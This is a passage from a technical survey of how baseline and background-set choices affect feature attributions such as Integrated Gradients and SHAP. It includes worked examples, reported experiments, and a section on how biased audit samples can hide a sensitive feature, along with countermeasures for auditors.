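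Using a background set also biases attributions toward some colours. Suppose the background intensities at some position are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A black pixel differs from them by 0.5 on average, while a mid-grey pixel differs by only 0.25, so mid-grey tends to get smaller attributions. In a linear model, the positive and negative differences cancel and the mid-grey pixel gets exactly zero, because averaging over the set is then the same as using the dataset mean as a single baseline. The set helps most when the model is strongly nonlinear.

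A set of baselines can also give attribution to the absence of a feature. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues explained how a model recognised handwritten zeros, using 100 random digit images as the baselines. The empty centre of the zero counted in favour of "zero", presumably because many other digits have ink there. A blank baseline would have given the centre no attribution, because the centre is empty in both images.

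### Which population should the baselines come from?

The next table shows how much the choice of population changes the attributions. Suppose a model scores a person's risk of death by adding 2 points per decade of age, adding 5 for men and subtracting 4 for physically active people. A score above 12 counts as high risk. An active man of 70 scores 14 + 5 − 4 = 15. The populations are invented. Because the model is linear, IG, DeepSHAP and exact Shapley values all give the attributions in the table.

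| Background set | Make-up of the set | Average score | Age | Sex | Activity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All training data | Average age 50, 50% men, 50% active | 10.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 | −2.0 | 4.5 |
| People with scores near 12 | Average age 56, 60% men, 55% active | 12.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | −1.8 | 3.0 |
| People at low risk | Average age 45, 45% men, 60% active | 8.85 | 5.0 | 2.75 | −1.6 | 6.15 |
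| Men of 70 | Age 70, 100% men, 30% active | 17.8 | 0 | 0 | −2.8 | −2.8 |

With **all training data** as the baseline, the attributions explain why an output differs from the model's average output. This is a reasonable default when the user has no narrower comparison in mind. But the average depends on the mix of cases, and developers often change that mix before training, for example by duplicating rare cases. A sample with the real frequencies then represents the population better than the training data does. The particle physicists' results also changed when they weighted collisions by how often they occur.

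One objection is that an explanation of one person's prediction shouldn't depend on people who are nothing like them. In *VARSHAP* (2025), one feature's SHAP attribution was positive with one dataset and negative with another, although the datasets differed only in a region far from the point being explained. The experiment used a separate model for each dataset, so differences between the models may have contributed, but the same thing can happen with a fixed model. In the table, for example, making the general population older would lower the man's attribution for age. This dependence is a fault if the user wants to know how the model behaves near this input, but it is to be expected if the user is asking why the man scores above average.

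**Cases with a neutral output** suit the question "Why did the model decide one way and not the other?" Hentschel's background set consists of such cases when he selects observations near a decision threshold. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, use a single training record close to the threshold as the baseline for IG and DeepLIFT. A single record is real data but may be unusual in other respects. For example, one person can score 12 because he is old and active, and another because he is a middle-aged man who takes no exercise. Using several such records makes the result depend less on any one of them.

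**Cases of another class** are useful for showing how a case differs from that class. For Shapley-based methods, El-Mahmoud and colleagues use harmless network traffic as the background, so the attributions for a suspected attack show how it differs from normal traffic. The user can select the other class by its true labels or by the model's predictions. True labels include all harmless traffic, even connections that the model wrongly flags. Predictions are better for finding out why the model raised an alarm, because they include only the traffic that the model lets through.

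**Matched cases** show what is unusual about a case among similar ones. Chen and colleagues explained a network that predicts from health survey data whether a person will die within 15 years. With 1,000 random people as the background, age and sex received much of the attribution for one 74-year-old man. When they instead used 1,000 men over 60, sex received no attribution, age received less, and physical activity received much more. Older people are less active than the general population, so an active man stands out more among them. The invented figures in the table show the same shift, from −2.0 to −2.8.

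Chen and colleagues chose matched groups automatically by using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the training data into eight clusters by age and sex. Each person's background set is the cluster with the closest centre. The researchers recommend clustering on meaningful features that people can't change, because people can't act on advice to change something like their age. The features need to be on comparable scales before clustering, or age in years will have far more influence than sex coded as 0 or 1.

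Chen and colleagues also ran a removal test on the older men, in which the matched set of baselines did much better than the general-population set. The test replaced each removed feature with the older men's average, so it measured how well the attributions explain a prediction relative to other older men. It can't show that older men are a better comparison group than the general population.

Matching removes credit from the features used for matching, however much the model relies on them. That suits a doctor who already knows that the patient is an old man. It would be a serious mistake for an auditor checking whether a lender's model uses sex, because a background set of men would give sex an attribution of zero for every male applicant.

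### How many baselines are enough?

A random background set gives an estimate of the average over the whole population. If the attributions from single baselines have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the average over n baselines is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If a feature's attribution varies with a standard deviation of 0.4 from baseline to baseline, the standard error of its average is 0.04 with 100 baselines and 0.013 with 1,000. Ten times the computation therefore reduces the error by a factor of about three. A larger set reduces only sampling error. If the baselines come from the wrong population, it gives a more precise estimate of the average attribution relative to that population.

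Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, report that the official SHAP documentation described 100 random training samples as an adequate background set. Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, report that some of the library's other explainers, those for exact Shapley values and for tree models, reduced any larger dataset to 100 random rows. A user who supplied 10,000 rows to that version would therefore have got the precision of only 100.

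Whether 100 baselines are enough depends on what the user wants to learn from the attributions. Yuan and colleagues tested the library's version of DeepSHAP on a small network that predicted deaths among intensive-care patients, using 44,918 admissions. They drew 100 background sets of each size they tested and compared the results. Increasing the size from 100 to 1,000 baselines reduced the variance of the attributions by a factor of 5 to 23, depending on the feature. The median factor was about 13, compared with the 10 that theory predicts.

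The rankings of features improved less. Yuan and colleagues divided each ranking into quarters and measured how much the features in each quarter overlapped between two rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap rose from 0.87 with 100 baselines to 0.92 with 1,000. A stricter score, based on how often the same features appear next to each other in the same order, rose from 0.43 to 0.64. The most and least important features kept their places better than those in the middle.

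This study covers one dataset and one network. Its rankings also combine attributions from more than 13,000 patients, which smooths out much of the variation, so a single patient's ranking is probably less stable.

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained single predictions using 100 baselines and five random seeds. In one example, a model confidently rejected a loan application, and two runs explaining that rejection had none of their top three features in common. They also found that the leading features can change even when the distance between two sets of attributions is small. The background set doesn't account for all of this instability, because the two slower Shapley estimators they tested sample combinations of features as well as baselines. DeepSHAP's results may be steadier, since only its background set varies.

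Small errors in attributions can change how features rank. Suppose two features have true attributions of 0.30 and 0.29, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.04, as in the example with 100 baselines. The two features will then appear in the wrong order in about 43% of runs. The user would need about 12,800 baselines for the gap to be twice its standard error. It is more sensible to report the two features as equally important.

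The user can estimate the required number of baselines from a pilot run. DeepSHAP computes a separate attribution for each baseline, so the user can keep these values and calculate their standard deviation. To get a standard error of 0.02 when the standard deviation is 0.4, the set needs (0.4/0.02)² = 400 baselines. Yuan and colleagues suggest timing a run with 100 baselines first, since run time grows in proportion to the size of the set. A matched set can often be smaller because its members are more alike. If matching halves the standard deviation to 0.2, 30 baselines give a standard error of 0.037, slightly lower than the 0.04 from 100 random ones.

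### Choosing fewer baselines more carefully

A random sample can contain too many cases of one kind and too few of another. In *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) replace random sampling with kernel thinning, an algorithm that selects a small subset that represents the full data more evenly. It looks for a subset on which a wide range of smooth functions have close to the same averages as on the full data. Selecting 128 rows from 20,000 took less than a second.

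They measured the error as the distance from the attributions computed with the full dataset, or with a much larger sample of it when the full dataset was too big. For expected gradients, kernel thinning reduced the error by 35% on handwritten digits, 40% on pictures of clothing and 21% on CIFAR-10. By the square-root rule, random sampling would need 2.4 times as many baselines to reduce its error by 35%, which fits their overall finding that it needs two to three times as many for the same error.

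Hwang and colleagues found that the same technique did not stop rankings from changing between runs. The two results are compatible. In the example with attributions of 0.30 and 0.29, a 35% reduction would lower the error from 0.04 to 0.026, but the features would still be in the wrong order in about 39% of runs.

Hwang and colleagues also tested a k-means summary, which replaces the background data with a few weighted cluster centres. It made repeated runs agree more closely, but the results could be far from those for the full data. Agreement between runs can therefore be misleading, because every run can repeat the same error. Chen and colleagues used k-means differently, taking the real people in one cluster as the background set.

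### Opposite attributions that cancel

An average attribution of zero can mean that a feature has no effect, or that its positive and negative attributions cancel out. Suppose a risk score rises steadily with blood pressure, and a patient's blood pressure is exactly average. Blood pressure gets an attribution of +1 against a low-pressure baseline and −1 against a high-pressure one. If the set has equal numbers of each, the average is 0. A reader might conclude that the model ignores blood pressure, although a change in it could move the score by a point either way.

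The attribution of zero is correct for explaining why this patient's score differs from the average. Averaging the absolute values of the attributions from the individual baselines shows whether the model uses the feature. This average is 1 for blood pressure. With IG or exact Shapley values, it is 0 for a feature that the model ignores, because such a feature gets an attribution of zero with every baseline.

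Absolute values have to be taken before averaging over baselines, because positive and negative attributions can cancel in the average. Chen and colleagues' image maps and Yuan and colleagues' rankings both use absolute values taken after averaging. A ranking over thousands of patients will usually still show that blood pressure matters, since few patients have exactly average blood pressure, but an explanation for one patient may not.

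Averages of absolute values don't add up to a difference in output, and they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. With expected gradients, the absolute values of single draws also include noise from the choice of α, so the user has to run IG in full for each baseline.

Another remedy is to split the background set and report the attributions for each part separately. In the example, the low-pressure half gives +1 and the high-pressure half gives −1, and completeness holds for both. But the user has to know which feature to split on. With dozens of features, splitting on one can leave cancellation in the others.

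### Mixtures that could not exist

Even if every baseline is a real case, a method may evaluate the model on impossible combinations of the baseline and the input. For example, a network-traffic model might receive the smallest and largest packet sizes of each connection. Suppose the input has sizes of 40 and 60 bytes, and the baseline has 500 and 1,500. An exact Shapley calculation will evaluate the model on the baseline's smallest size and the input's largest, which describes a connection whose smallest packet has 500 bytes and whose largest has 60.

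IG and expected gradients avoid this mixture because they move all features together, but they create blends of the input and the baseline. If one column is 1 for the TCP protocol and another is 1 for UDP, the midpoint between a TCP connection and a UDP connection has 0.5 in both columns. DeepSHAP runs the network only on the input and the baselines, but its results approximate Shapley values that are defined through mixtures. Using real baselines therefore doesn't guarantee a meaningful answer.

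These impossible inputs matter because of the unseen-data effect. El-Mahmoud and colleagues list rules that valid traffic records must obey, such as that the largest value can't be below the average or that TCP flags must be zero outside TCP. They prove that if a method evaluates models only on valid records, two models that agree on all valid records get the same attributions. If the method also evaluates them on invalid records, their attributions can differ even though the models behave identically on real traffic.

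They repair invalid mixtures before passing them to the model. This works for KernelSHAP, a slower method that evaluates mixtures explicitly. DeepSHAP doesn't allow this repair, so they only give it a background of harmless traffic. Their version of IG avoids fractional values for features such as the protocol, but El-Mahmoud and colleagues caution that the rest of the path may still break the rules.

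They tested the modified methods on neural networks for four intrusion-detection datasets, with mixed results. They measured how well attributions predict the effect of replacing features with their averages. IG's score fell from 0.57 to 0.43, DeepLIFT's rose from 0.51 to 0.54, and the Shapley-based method's hardly changed (0.63 to 0.62). The modified IG and DeepLIFT also used a different baseline from the standard versions, so the effect of the rules alone isn't clear. Some of the records created by replacing features with averages may also be invalid.

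*RelShap* (2026) takes background values from a lookup table so that related columns stay consistent. This works only if the table contains all the values needed to fill in the missing features, so an unusual input may have no suitable entry.

Chen and colleagues point out that matched baselines also help, because a mixture of two men in their seventies is less likely to be absurd than a mixture of an old man and a young woman. They don't measure how much matching helps, and it can't prevent every impossible combination. A more thorough solution is to average only over data that agree with the input on the features being kept, but this requires estimating how all the features vary together, which is difficult when there are many. It can also give credit to features that the model never uses, as it did in Sundararajan and Najmi's diabetes model.

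### Sets chosen to hide a feature

Because the result is an average over baselines, whoever selects the baselines can influence it without changing the model. Laberge and colleagues consider a company whose model gives different average scores to two groups, such as men and women. The company claims that the difference comes from legitimate features. An auditor checks this claim with Shapley values, but for privacy reasons sees only a small sample of records, which the company selects.

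Laberge and colleagues showed that the company could choose real records that made the sensitive feature look much less important. They did this 46 times on four datasets, with samples of 200 records. The sensitive feature's attribution fell by a median of about 90% on two datasets and about 50% on the other two. In one example, gender fell from the largest negative attribution in an income model to sixth place.

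The auditor in this scenario knew the model's outputs for the entire dataset and used statistical tests to compare them with the sample's outputs. The tests consistently failed to detect the manipulation. A background set can therefore have a normal-looking range of outputs and still be unrepresentative in the features that matter.

The main method hides only one feature at a time, and the experiments used the exact and tree-based explainers, not DeepSHAP. DeepSHAP averages over a background set in the same way, so it is probably vulnerable too, though its approximation errors could change how well a manipulation works.

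Baniecki and colleagues suggest that kernel thinning could reduce the risk, because its output depends less on the choice of random seed. They did not test this. It would help only if the auditor ran the algorithm on the complete data, since a company that selects the data beforehand can still influence the outcome.

Having the auditor draw the sample gives stronger protection. If the company can't hand over all its records, it could first commit to a fixed, numbered dataset, and the auditor could then request records by randomly chosen numbers. This prevents the company from picking convenient records but not from falsifying them. The company and the auditor still need to agree on which population to sample from, and they should do so before anyone has seen the attributions.

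## Methods that construct a baseline or reduce dependence on it

Choosing a baseline or background set by hand means deciding what counts as missing. Several methods automate this decision but still rely on assumptions, for example that equal class probabilities mean an absence of information. The original evaluations mostly used standard image datasets, where the true baseline is unknown.

### Searching for an uninformative input

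Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, defines an uninformative input by the model's own uncertainty. Entropy measures how evenly a classifier spreads its probability. With ten classes it runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to about 2.30, when each class has 10%. The maximum-entropy baseline is the input with the highest entropy:

$$x'=\arg\max_{x} H\bigl(\mathrm{softmax}(f(x))\bigr),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$$

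The algorithm computes the gradient of the entropy with respect to each pixel, changes the pixels slightly to raise the entropy, and repeats. The resulting baseline doesn't depend on the input being explained, so one search per model is enough.

Tan tested the highest-entropy baseline on small tabular datasets whose labels depended jointly on a known subset of the features, so a network with perfect accuracy had to use all of that subset. Tan gave every feature the same baseline value, tried each value in the data's range, and compared IG's attributions with the known relevant features. The value that gave the closest match was near the one with the highest entropy.

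This is the closest any method in this section comes to being tested against a known true baseline, though Tan knew which features were relevant but not the true baseline. Part of the result is also explained by the blind spot, which gives no credit to a feature that equals its baseline value. The features in the published examples are 0 or 1, so a baseline of 0 or 1 matches some feature of almost every input. A baseline between 0 and 1 avoids this whether or not it represents absence.

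For images, Tan compared one learned value shared by all pixels with a separate learned value for each pixel. The scores below come from a removal test in which higher is better.

| Network | Zero | One learned value | A learned value per pixel | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 0.272 | 0.277 | 0.321 | 0.274 |
| Convolutional, handwritten digits | 0.531 | 0.542 | 0.511 | 0.493 |
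| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 0.383 | 0.390 | 0.445 | 0.451 |

Learning a value for each pixel improved results on two of the networks and worsened them on the third. On ResNet18, ordinary noise did slightly better. The test replaced removed pixels with the maximum-entropy baseline, which may favour attributions computed from that same baseline.

A user could learn baseline values for a different target, such as an output equal to the base rate of a disease. Whatever the target output, many different inputs can produce it.

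In AttributionLab's colour task, an image with 500 pixels of each of the four colours gets a probability of 25% for each colour, exactly as an empty background does. Both images have maximum entropy, so the search could return either one, even though the first is full of the features that the network counts.

### Generating a realistic alternative

To explain why a model chose one class over another, a user can look for a baseline that is a realistic input of the other class and differs as little as possible from the original. The training data may not contain a close match, so *GANMEX* (Shih, Tien and Karnin, 2021) generates one with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones.

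They adapted StarGAN, a network that translates images from one class to another, and used the classifier they wanted to explain as its judge of class. The classifier's weights stay fixed while the generator learns to minimise

$$L=\lambda_1\log\bigl(1-D(\tilde x)\bigr)-\lambda_2\log S_c(\tilde x)+\lambda_3\lVert x-G(\tilde x,c_0)\rVert_1+\lambda_4\lVert x-\tilde x\rVert_1$$

Here x is the original image, x̃ is the generated baseline, G is the generator, c is the target class and c₀ is the original class. The λs weight the terms. The first term is low when the discriminator D classifies the baseline as real, and the second is low when the classifier S assigns it to the target class. The third is low when G can turn the baseline back into the original, and including it helps training converge. The last keeps the baseline close to the original. When the original was a handwritten 0 and the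 target class was 6, the generator kept the C-shaped left side, erased the top right and closed the lower loop.

Shih and colleagues measured the effect on images made by pasting objects onto background scenes. The attributions should lie on the part that differs between two classes, which is the object when the classes share a scene and the scene when they share an object. The score is the average absolute attribution on the shared area divided by the average on the area that differs, so lower is better.

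| Baseline | Classes differ in object | Classes differ in scene |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.711 | 2.440 |
| Nearest training image of the target class | 0.850 | 1.254 |
| GANMEX | 0.459 | 1.027 |
| Random images of the target class (expected gradients) | 0.610 | 1.074 |

GANMEX scored best in both columns. Random images of the target class came close when the scenes differed, so much of the improvement over the zero baseline there seems to come from using a baseline from the target class. Even GANMEX scored above 1 in that column, so the shared object still received slightly more attribution per pixel than the scene. GANMEX's advantage is also partly built in, because its generator tries to leave shared areas unchanged and IG gives unchanged pixels zero attribution even if the classifier uses them.

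The fixed classifier was essential. When Shih and colleagues trained a GAN with its own classifier instead, its baselines for handwritten digits were similar to GANMEX's. But neither these baselines nor the attribution maps changed much after the researchers randomized the weights of the classifier being explained, so the maps can't reveal much about that classifier. GANMEX's maps did change, as good explanations must, although maps from a bad baseline would also change if the baseline depended on the classifier.

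GANMEX is based on the assumption that the closest realistic member of the other class is the right comparison. This suits questions about the difference between two classes better than questions about the absence of features. Shih and colleagues found that the quality of GANMEX baselines depends on the number of classes, the number of images in each, the image size and the difficulty of the task, but they had no true baseline for comparison. Geiger and colleagues had a true baseline in their brain-scan experiment but used other generators, so their results support the general strategy more than GANMEX itself.

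Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, avoid training a generator. Their method begins with a real image of another class, called the reference, and then changes the original image until the network represents the two similarly:

1. Record the activations in the network's penultimate layer for the reference and for the original image.
2. Compute how a small change in each pixel would alter the distance between the two sets of activations.
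3. Move the image a short, fixed distance in the direction that reduces this difference, and repeat.
4. Use the final image as the baseline and the series of intermediate images as the integration path.

With h for the activations, x_r for the reference and δ for the total change, the search minimises

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert h(x+\delta)-h(x_r)\rVert_2^2$$

The baseline is x + δ, not the reference itself. If the search works, pixels that don't help to separate the two images barely change and so receive little attribution. But nothing in this objective requires the result to look realistic. The search resembles an adversarial attack, which can change a network's activations through edits a person would hardly notice.

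Zhuo and Ge report that IG² gives better attributions than earlier methods on six datasets. A later comparison by Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, was less favourable. It scored IG² with DiffID, a measure from Yang, Akhtar and colleagues' *Local Path Integration for Attribution*. DiffID adds pixels in order of attribution, most important first, and averages the model's confidence along the way. It then removes pixels in the same order, averages again, and subtracts the second average from the first. A higher score is better, because a good ranking makes confidence rise early as pixels are added and fall early as they are removed.

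IG² beat standard IG on ImageNet and on pet photographs with all three networks tested. On flower photographs it did worse than IG with all three, and with ResNet18 it scored 0.019 against IG's 0.177. Kim and colleagues drew the references at random, so a more careful choice might have helped. IG² still requires the user to choose a reference, and it assumes that the distance between the input and the reference inside the network reflects the relevant differences. These experiments had no known true baseline either.

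### Building a set of baselines automatically

*A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces Shapley Integrated Gradients, which builds a set of baselines from the input itself. The method divides an image into patches and makes each baseline by keeping some patches and replacing the rest with a default value. It then runs IG from each baseline to the full image and averages the results.

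The aim is to bring IG closer to Shapley values, which also depend on inputs with only some features present. To illustrate the difference, we calculated both for the earlier function min(x₁, x₂) with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). IG gives (1, 0), while Baseline Shapley gives (0.5, 0.5).

| Baseline | Features kept | Weight | IG from this baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | none | 1/2 | (1, 0) |
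| (1, 0) | x₁ | 1/4 | (0, 1) |
| (0, 3) | x₂ | 1/4 | (1, 0) |
| Weighted average | | | (0.75, 0.25) |

Liu and colleagues report that their attributions closely followed the Shapley values in GridWorld, a simple maze simulation.

The sampling used for larger inputs needs care. Shapley values give equal total weight to every number of kept features, but the published pseudocode picks each number in proportion to the weight of a single combination of that size, which favours very small and very large numbers. With ten patches, about 86% of the baselines would keep either no patches or all but one, compared with 20% under equal weighting. The code used in the experiments may differ from the pseudocode.

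The default value is also still a baseline chosen by hand. If it is black, every partial image has black patches, which can cause the unseen-data effect. Agreement with Shapley values computed using the same default doesn't rule out this problem.

Yang and colleagues' local path integration draws its baselines from real images whose class scores are similar to the input's. It runs the model on the training data and uses k-means to sort the images into a few clusters by their class scores. It then splits each cluster further and represents each part by the image nearest its centre. To explain an input, the method finds the input's cluster, draws 20 of these representatives, giving larger parts more weight, and applies the sampling procedure of expected gradients.

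Yang and colleagues motivate their method with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1 and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. At (1.5, 1.5), IG with a zero baseline gives (2.5, 3.5). They call this misleading because x₁ has three times the effect of x₂ near that point. A baseline of (1.2, 1.2) gives (0.9, 0.3), which has the 3:1 ratio they expect. But both attributions are correct for their respective baselines. The path from zero passes through a region where x₂ matters more, and a user who wants to know why the output is 6 rather than 0 needs an attribution that includes that region.

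On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, local path integration had better insertion and deletion scores than the other path methods that Yang and colleagues tested, though its margin over expected gradients was sometimes small. With ResNet-34, average confidence during insertion, where higher is better, was 0.547 for local path integration and 0.526 for expected gradients. During deletion, where lower is better, it was 0.257 and 0.259. Plain gradients had a better deletion score than either method, at 0.175.

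The method assumes that images with similar outputs can together represent missing features. Features that the whole cluster shares tend to get little credit, as they do with any matched background set. If every image in the cluster shows a dog, the attributions are more likely to explain what is unusual about this dog than why the network classified the image as a dog. The experiments used photographs without known true baselines, so they can't show whether the cluster lacks the right features.

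### Changing the path

FRInGe, from Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, specifies the starting point as an output. Like Tan, they take equal probabilities to mean no information. They draw a path from the model's actual prediction to equal probabilities, then move the input step by step so that its prediction follows that path. With p for the actual prediction and q for the equal one, the path is

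$$\sqrt{p(\alpha)}=\frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\sqrt{p}+\frac{\sin(\alpha\theta)}{\sin\theta}\sqrt{q},\qquad \cos\theta=\sum_c\sqrt{p_c q_c}$$

This path is the shortest between two predictions under a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. For a two-class prediction of 90%, it passes through about 72% at the halfway point and ends at 50%.

At each step, the algorithm searches for a change to the image that brings the prediction closer to the next point on the path. It also penalises large or jagged changes and limits the step length. Like IG, it sums the gradients of the class score along the path. It then reverses the sign so that the attributions run from the uninformative end to the input.

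In one example without the penalty on jagged changes, the model's uncertainty rose substantially while the image still looked almost the same as the original. The model can therefore be uncertain about an input that still shows the object, a weakness shared by the maximum-entropy search. The penalty reduces this problem but adds an assumption about what images should look like.

FRInGe also doesn't always reach equal probabilities. For ResNet-50, the remaining gap averaged 2.4 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 6.9 is complete certainty about one of 1,000 classes. A prediction spread evenly over only about 90 classes would have the same gap. This average was measured without the limit on how far pixels can move in one step, and adding the limit tends to widen the gap. Completeness holds for whatever endpoint the method reaches, up to numerical error, so the attributions can have the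 correct total even when the endpoint is far from equal probabilities.

Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on six ImageNet networks. Its clearest advantage was on a score that measures whether the size of the attributions tracks changes in confidence as pixels appear. FRInGe had the highest average on this score for five networks, but a method based on blurring did better on ordinary insertion and deletion. FRInGe took 4.7 to 22.3 times as long as IG with 300 steps. On ResNet-18, for example, it took 55 seconds per image, compared with 2.9 for IG. ImageNet has no true baseline, so these results don't test whether equal probabilities are the right starting point.

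Spectral Integrated Gradients keeps an ordinary baseline and changes only the route from it. Kim and colleagues argue that a straight path introduces fine detail too early, and that the network's erratic response to it adds noise to the attributions. Their method uses singular value decomposition, which writes the difference between input and baseline as a sum of simple patterns ordered by size:

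$$x-x'=\sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top},\qquad \gamma(\alpha)=x'+\sum_i \phi_i(\alpha)\,\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$$

σ_i is the size of pattern i, and φ_i rises from 0 to 1 as that pattern fades in. With the recommended setting, the largest pattern fades in over the first 40% of the path. A pattern half as large fades in between 30% and 70%, and the smallest ones appear towards the end. In photographs the large patterns are mostly broad shapes, so the image becomes recognisable before it becomes detailed.

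Kim and colleagues used ResNet18 and 500 ImageNet photographs to check how much the choice of baseline affects DiffID. Guided IG, the other method in the comparison, first changes the pixels to which the output is least sensitive.

| Method | Zero baseline | Mean colour | Blurred copy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
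| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

The new method had the highest average score and the smallest range. Replacing the zero baseline with a blurred copy almost doubled standard IG's score, while the spectral method scored slightly higher with the zero baseline.

A method can be stable across baselines without being correct. One that ignored the network and ranked pixels by their distance from the centre of the image would have a range of exactly 0. Two maps can also get similar scores while highlighting different pixels. DiffID, like other removal scores, depends on what replaces the missing pixels.

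The curved path may explain some of the stability, because it reduces the blind spot for pixels that match the baseline. Suppose the four pixels in a two-by-two image differ from the baseline by 1, 1, 1 and 0. If the patterns arrive strictly one at a time, the fourth pixel rises to about 0.45 and then returns to 0. It can receive attribution if the output responds differently as the pixel rises than as it falls. That attribution is hard to interpret, since the pixel has the same value in the input and the baseline.

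Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method still needs a fixed baseline, and that the mathematical argument for its path doesn't guarantee faithful attributions. It takes about 16% longer than IG, so it is a practical way to check IG's results on photographs. A pilot study found little reason to prefer it for text. The method assumes that large patterns should come first, and its evaluation on standard photograph collections doesn't show whether it would correct a wrong baseline in cases where the true one is known.

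### Training the model to handle missing features

A developer who controls the training can give absence a meaning in advance. Random masking does this by hiding some features in each training example while keeping the label:

1. Reserve a value that means "missing", or add an extra input that marks each feature as present or absent.
2. For each training example, draw a masking rate between 0 and 1 and hide each feature with that probability.
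3. Train the network to predict the original label from what remains.
4. Use the input with every feature hidden as the baseline.

If the masks are random and the network learns well, its best prediction is the average outcome among cases that match the visible features. When all features are hidden, its best prediction is the average over all cases, which is the output a true baseline should give.

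The masking rate determines how often training includes a fully hidden example. If the developer hides each feature with probability one half, about one example in 1,024 will be fully hidden for a network with ten features, and practically none will be for a network that classifies handwritten digits of 784 pixels. Drawing the rate uniformly between 0 and 1 raises these frequencies to one in 11 and one in 785. A shortage of fully hidden examples in training may be why the mask token did slightly worse than the other baselines for BERTAgent.

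The reserved value should also differ from any code that already marks missing data, such as the hospital's code for blood tests a patient hasn't had. Otherwise the network's output at the baseline will reflect whatever it has learned from that code.

Retraining experiments offer some indirect support. Kim and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked pixels of CIFAR-10 images with mean values and trained new networks from scratch, so that the networks could learn to treat the replacements as uninformative. With half the pixels replaced, accuracy was still about 30% using the spectral method's ranking, compared with 10% for guessing, so a network can learn to work with many pixels missing. But they were comparing attribution methods and didn't use the replacement values as a baseline for the retrained networks. Their masks also followed the attributions, and the shape of such a mask, unlike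 that of a random one, can reveal what the image shows.

Masked training should suit Shapley values better than IG, because the network is trained on the mixtures of present and missing features that a Shapley calculation uses, but not on the intermediate feature values along IG's path. DeepSHAP benefits from a baseline that was used in training, but it still has approximation errors.

The main drawback is that the explained model may no longer be the deployed one. Yang and colleagues make this objection to tests that retrain a network, and it applies equally to explanations. Suppose two features always have the same value, and the deployed model returns the first. For an input of (4, 4) and a baseline output of 0, its exact Shapley values are (4, 0). A model trained with masking has to return 4 when only one of the features is masked, so its Shapley values are (2, 2). The two models agree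 on every complete input, but the second set of values gives credit to a feature that the deployed model never uses.

The developer can avoid this mismatch by deploying the masked model itself, after checking how much accuracy it loses on complete inputs. If a different model is already in use, the developer would have to replace it with the masked model.

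## Why removal tests do not settle which baseline is right

Most evaluations of the methods in the previous section used removal tests, which replace features in order of attribution and measure how the output changes. These tests are popular because they work on any trained model, even when nobody knows its true baseline. *Learn to Rank* (2026) still uses the two most common ones, insertion and deletion, to compare attribution methods for an image classifier. But whoever runs a removal test must also choose what to put in place of the removed features.

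### Insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-N

Deletion works as follows:

1. Rank the features from highest to lowest attribution.
2. Give the top-ranked feature a replacement value, such as black for a pixel, and run the model.
3. Replace the next feature too, run the model again, and continue until every feature has its replacement value.
4. Plot the output against the share of features replaced and measure the area under the curve.

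A small area is good, because the output should fall quickly if the ranking puts the most important features first. Insertion goes the other way. It starts with every feature at its replacement value and restores the real values in the same order, so a large area is good. With u₁, u₂, … for the ranked features, x for the input, r for the replacement values and d for the number of features,

$$\mathrm{Deletion}=\sum_{i=1}^{d} f\bigl(r_{\{u_1,\ldots,u_i\}};\,x_{\text{rest}}\bigr),\qquad \mathrm{Insertion}=\sum_{i=1}^{d} f\bigl(x_{\{u_1,\ldots,u_i\}};\,r_{\text{rest}}\bigr)$$

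Both tests use only the order of the attributions. Sensitivity-N also uses their sizes and signs:

1. Pick N features at random, replace them and record how much the output changes.
2. Add up the attributions of those N features.
3. Repeat many times with new random picks, and compute the correlation between the output changes and the sums.
4. Do the same for other values of N.

A high correlation means that the attributions predict the effect of removing groups of features.

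### The replacement value is itself a baseline

Setting a pixel to black to remove it assumes that black represents absence, as does a black baseline. In a linear model, replacing feature i, which has weight w_i, with r_i lowers the output by w_i(x_i − r_i), which is IG's attribution with r as the baseline. Ranking features by IG with baseline r therefore gives the lowest deletion score when the test also replaces features with their values in r.

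The model f = x₁ + x₂ outputs 10 for the input (4, 6). With the baseline (0, 0), IG attributes 4 to x₁ and 6 to x₂, so x₂ ranks first. With the baseline (0, 5), it attributes 4 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, so x₁ ranks first. The deletion scores below are calculated for illustration, and lower scores are better.

| Ranking | Replacement values (0, 0) | Replacement values (0, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| IG from (0, 0) | 4 | 14 |
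| IG from (0, 5) | 6 | 11 |
| Random order, on average | 5 | 12.5 |

Each baseline scores best when the test uses it for the replacement values, and does worse than a random order when the test uses the other one. Insertion ranks the baselines the same way. In Sensitivity-N with N = 1, each baseline has a correlation of 1 with its own replacement values and −1 with the other's, though with only two features no other values are possible. Both sets of attributions are correct for their own comparison, so the test shows only which baseline matches the replacement values, not which one represents absence.

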